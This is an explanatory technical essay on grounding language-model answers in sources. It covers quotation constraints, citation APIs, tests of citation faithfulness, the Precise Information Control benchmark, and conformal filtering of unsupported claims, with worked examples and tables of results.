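A looser rule lets the model answer in its own words but requires a genuine quotation for each claim. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, GopherCite, built from DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. The model writes a claim, a document title and a quotation, separated by special markers. The software allows any token in the claim, but only an exact title and exact document text in the other two parts.

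GopherCite could answer "Three" and quote the years, but the constraint would also allow it to answer "Two" and quote the same years. The quoted years let a reader catch the error by counting. A program could also count them if the developer had the model quote each year separately.

The constraint matters because, without it, the model quoted exactly only about 75% of the time after its first round of fine-tuning. But human raters judged only 80% of the full system's answers to a set of factual questions to be both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions that needed explanations. Quotations in this format can join separate fragments with an ellipsis, which would allow "Argentina won the World Cup in [...] 2022".

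GopherCite writes the claim before the quotation, so the quotation can't influence the claim, though the model has the documents in its prompt throughout. Jain and colleagues put the quotations first, which at least allows the answer to depend on them.

A developer without access to logits can get the same guarantee by searching the document for each quotation and rejecting any that isn't there. A simpler option is to have the model identify a passage and let software copy the text. The programmer Simon Willison credits this pattern, called deterministic quoting, to Matt Yeung and notes that Anthropic's citation feature handles the difficult parts.

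That feature, which Anthropic (2025) announced for its Claude models, splits documents into sentences. The model outputs references in a fixed format, and software turns them into the cited text and its location. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation says these references are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", but a valid pointer can still lead to a sentence that doesn't support the claim. Endex, a customer that builds tools for financial firms, reported that source hallucinations and formatting problems fell from 10% to 0%. This result is consistent with a mechanism that rules out invalid pointers, but it doesn't measure how often the cited sentences support the claims.

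The model also decides when to cite. Anthropic warns that a response may contain few or no citations if the model is prompted to return only JSON, and that the API doesn't guarantee a citation for every extracted value. The API can't cite images, or scanned PDFs without extractable text.

Other providers offer weaker or less precise links to sources. In OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, the developer instructs the model to output a source's identifier, and the developer's own software finds the exact location. That software should therefore also check that the identifier exists. C# Corner's *Google Expands Gemini API File Search* reports that Google's tool now points to the page of a PDF, so the reader has more text to check than if it pointed to a single sentence.

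### Whether a citation shows what the model used

A genuine quotation may support a claim without having helped produce it. Wallat and colleagues set out two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the answer should change or the model should rely on other evidence or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

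Their experiment with planted words tested the second condition, and so did Khan and Bhuyan's repetition of it. Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model that cites the altered passage, which contains the planted words, may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result.

They also show that such a test can easily mislead. When they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time. Without the planted words, it cited the passage 100% of the time, because the passages were chosen from those the answer already cited.

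*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a citation is faithful. It uses activation patching, which replaces parts of the model's internal calculation, to find the components that influence citing. The argument is correct for a single answer, but comparing the answers before and after swapping the cited sentence can show that the answer depends on it, without examining the model's internals.

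Training can use a similar test as its reward. As He and colleagues describe it, *SelfCite* (2025) trains a model to cite using a reward based on removing parts of the context. This reward comes closer to measuring dependence than a check for support would. But it doesn't necessarily improve the answers. In He and colleagues' tests, with citations stripped out, an 8-billion-parameter SelfCite model found 52.2% of the correct answers to ambiguous questions, about the same as the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B.

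### Long texts that contain only supplied claims

Quotation rules suit short answers better than biographies or summaries, which have to combine many facts in new sentences. For these longer texts, He and colleagues proposed a strict task in 2025 called Precise Information Control. The model receives a list of short, self-contained claims and must write a long text from them without adding any information. The text must include every claim in the full version of the task, but may omit some in the partial version.

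The benchmark has about 1,200 examples from eight tasks. One language model splits each output into claims, and another checks each claim against the list. The full version uses F1, which combines the share of output claims that are on the list with the share of listed claims that are in the output. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better for every measure except F1.

| Model | Full: F1 | Full: outputs with any error | Partial: unsupported claims | Partial: outputs with any |
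|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 96.3 | 26.4 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.5 | 86.9 | 25.7 | 50.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4 | 83.7 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 72.1 | 9.8 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 81.9 | 88.3 | 12.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned and preference-trained | 91.0 | 72.0 | 6.7 | 47.1 |

(The last figure doesn't match the paper's results for the two partial tasks, which are both 50.7%.) The eight other open models made at least one error in 86–96% of outputs in the full version and 54–68% in the partial version.

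He and colleagues overstate the problem when they summarise the results as showing that leading models hallucinate in over 70% of outputs, because the full version also counts omissions as errors. In the partial version, which counts only additions, GPT-4o made at least one in 32% of outputs. The automatic checker also makes errors. If it independently misjudged one claim in 100, it would find errors in about 40% of flawless biographies with 50 claims each. The models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures describe that period.

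To teach the model to rely on the claims it is given, the preference training uses pairs of texts. The researchers removed some claims from each list and had the fine-tuned model write a second text from the shorter list. The original text is the better response to the full list, but the second text is better when the model is given the shorter list, which no longer supports everything in the original. The preferred response therefore depends on which claims the model has been given.

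Pasting the claims together is the only approach here that is guaranteed to satisfy the rule. But when a language model graded how well responses followed the user's instructions, pasted claims averaged 2.01 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for the original Llama and 3.92 for the version with both stages of training.

### Checking the evidence before the model runs

A gate can check whether the evidence is usable before the model sees the question. Ordinary code can confirm that a file arrived and opens, that an image isn't a single colour, that a PDF contains extractable text, and that the patient number matches the request. If any check fails, the software returns an error message without running the model. This guarantees that the model can't describe a missing X-ray, or answer after any other failure the gate tests for. The checks need almost no computation.

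Deciding whether a document contains the answer is harder. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) keep only retrieved passages that are likely to come from the correct source. This improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets. The selection comes with a statistical guarantee, but they caution that the guarantee doesn't hold generally, because its main assumption depends on how the search step works.

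Many systems instead leave the decision to the model. Khan and Bhuyan, for example, told the model to reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer. Given identical passages, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 37% of the questions in one set, and a search agent trained from it declined 52%. Models given the same instruction can evidently apply quite different thresholds, and these figures don't show which was closer to right.

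The system can also decide whether to decline after it generates an answer. Menick and colleagues used a reward model to score GopherCite's answers and withheld the lowest-scoring third. The share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90% on the factual questions. For every 100 questions, that means roughly 60 good answers and 7 bad ones instead of 80 and 20, so the system withheld about 20 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones.

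### Dropping claims with a statistical guarantee

Conformal factuality sets such a threshold so that the error rate has a known limit. It splits an answer into claims, scores each one and removes those with low scores. The threshold comes from n calibration questions, for which someone has labelled every claim in the model's answers as supported or unsupported:

1. For each calibration question, the software finds the highest score of any unsupported claim. If there is none, it records minus infinity.
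2. It sorts these n numbers from lowest to highest.
3. It takes the number at position k = ⌈(n + 1) × t⌉ as the threshold, where t is the target, such as 0.9, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, it keeps only claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose there are nine calibration questions. Four answers have no unsupported claims, and the highest-scoring unsupported claims in the other five score 0.31, 0.42, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.90. With a target of 80%, k is 8 and the threshold is 0.63. If the new question resembles the others, the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most two times in ten. Otherwise, every claim that remains is supported.

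With a target of 90%, k is 9, so the threshold is 0.90. One confident mistake forces the system to drop every claim that scores 0.90 or less, including the true ones. With a target of 95%, k is 10, which is more than the number of calibration questions, so the system has to drop every claim. A target of 95% needs at least 19 calibration questions, and a target of 99% needs at least 99.

Rehman and Yeh (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which could search Wikipedia up to three times per question. They used 60 questions from each dataset and repeatedly split them into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. In the table, "answered" is the percentage of questions for which at least one claim remained, and "supported" is the percentage of those answers in which every remaining claim had support.

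| Target | Natural Questions, answered | Supported | TriviaQA, answered | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100.0 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 85.3 |
| 80% | 79.3 | 78.1 | 98.5 | 85.7 |
| 90% | 51.4 | 84.5 | 74.4 | 89.4 |
| 95% | 17.2 | 89.1 | 51.2 | 95.6 |

At the 95% target, the system answered only 17% of the questions in Natural Questions. The guarantee still holds because an empty answer counts as fully supported, but only 89% of the answers users did receive were fully supported. Llama 3.1 8B did little better, answering 21% of the questions.

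Far more questions still get a fully supported answer with a modest target than with a strict one. On Natural Questions, about 65 in 100 questions got a fully supported answer without the filter, about 60 with an 80% target, and about 15 with a 95% target. The 80% target also roughly halved the number of answers with an unsupported claim. These figures don't measure whether the remaining claims answered the question.

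Some of the loss comes from this set-up. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, k is 30, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim sets the threshold. With 1,000 questions, 49 scores could lie above it. The claim scores also came from text similarity, and "Argentina has won two World Cups" is about as similar to the document as the version with "three", so a threshold that rejects the false claim also rejects the true one. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that small models that judge whether the source entails a claim matched or beat scores from much larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

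The guarantee assumes that calibration questions and future ones are exchangeable, meaning they could equally well have come in any order from the same source. It applies to the average over such questions, not to each one. It also depends on the labels being accurate, and in Rehman and Yeh's experiment the labels were GPT-6 Luna's judgments of whether its own claims were supported.

Chen and colleagues tested cases where the assumption fails. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims from Qwen3-4B, the share of fully factual outputs could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

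A developer therefore has to recalibrate after changing the model, the prompt, the search step or the kind of document. Even a recalibrated filter can only remove claims. If the model writes "Two" about the Argentina document, the filter can at best leave the user with no answer. The system could then show the most relevant sentence from the document, copied by software, and let the user count the wins.
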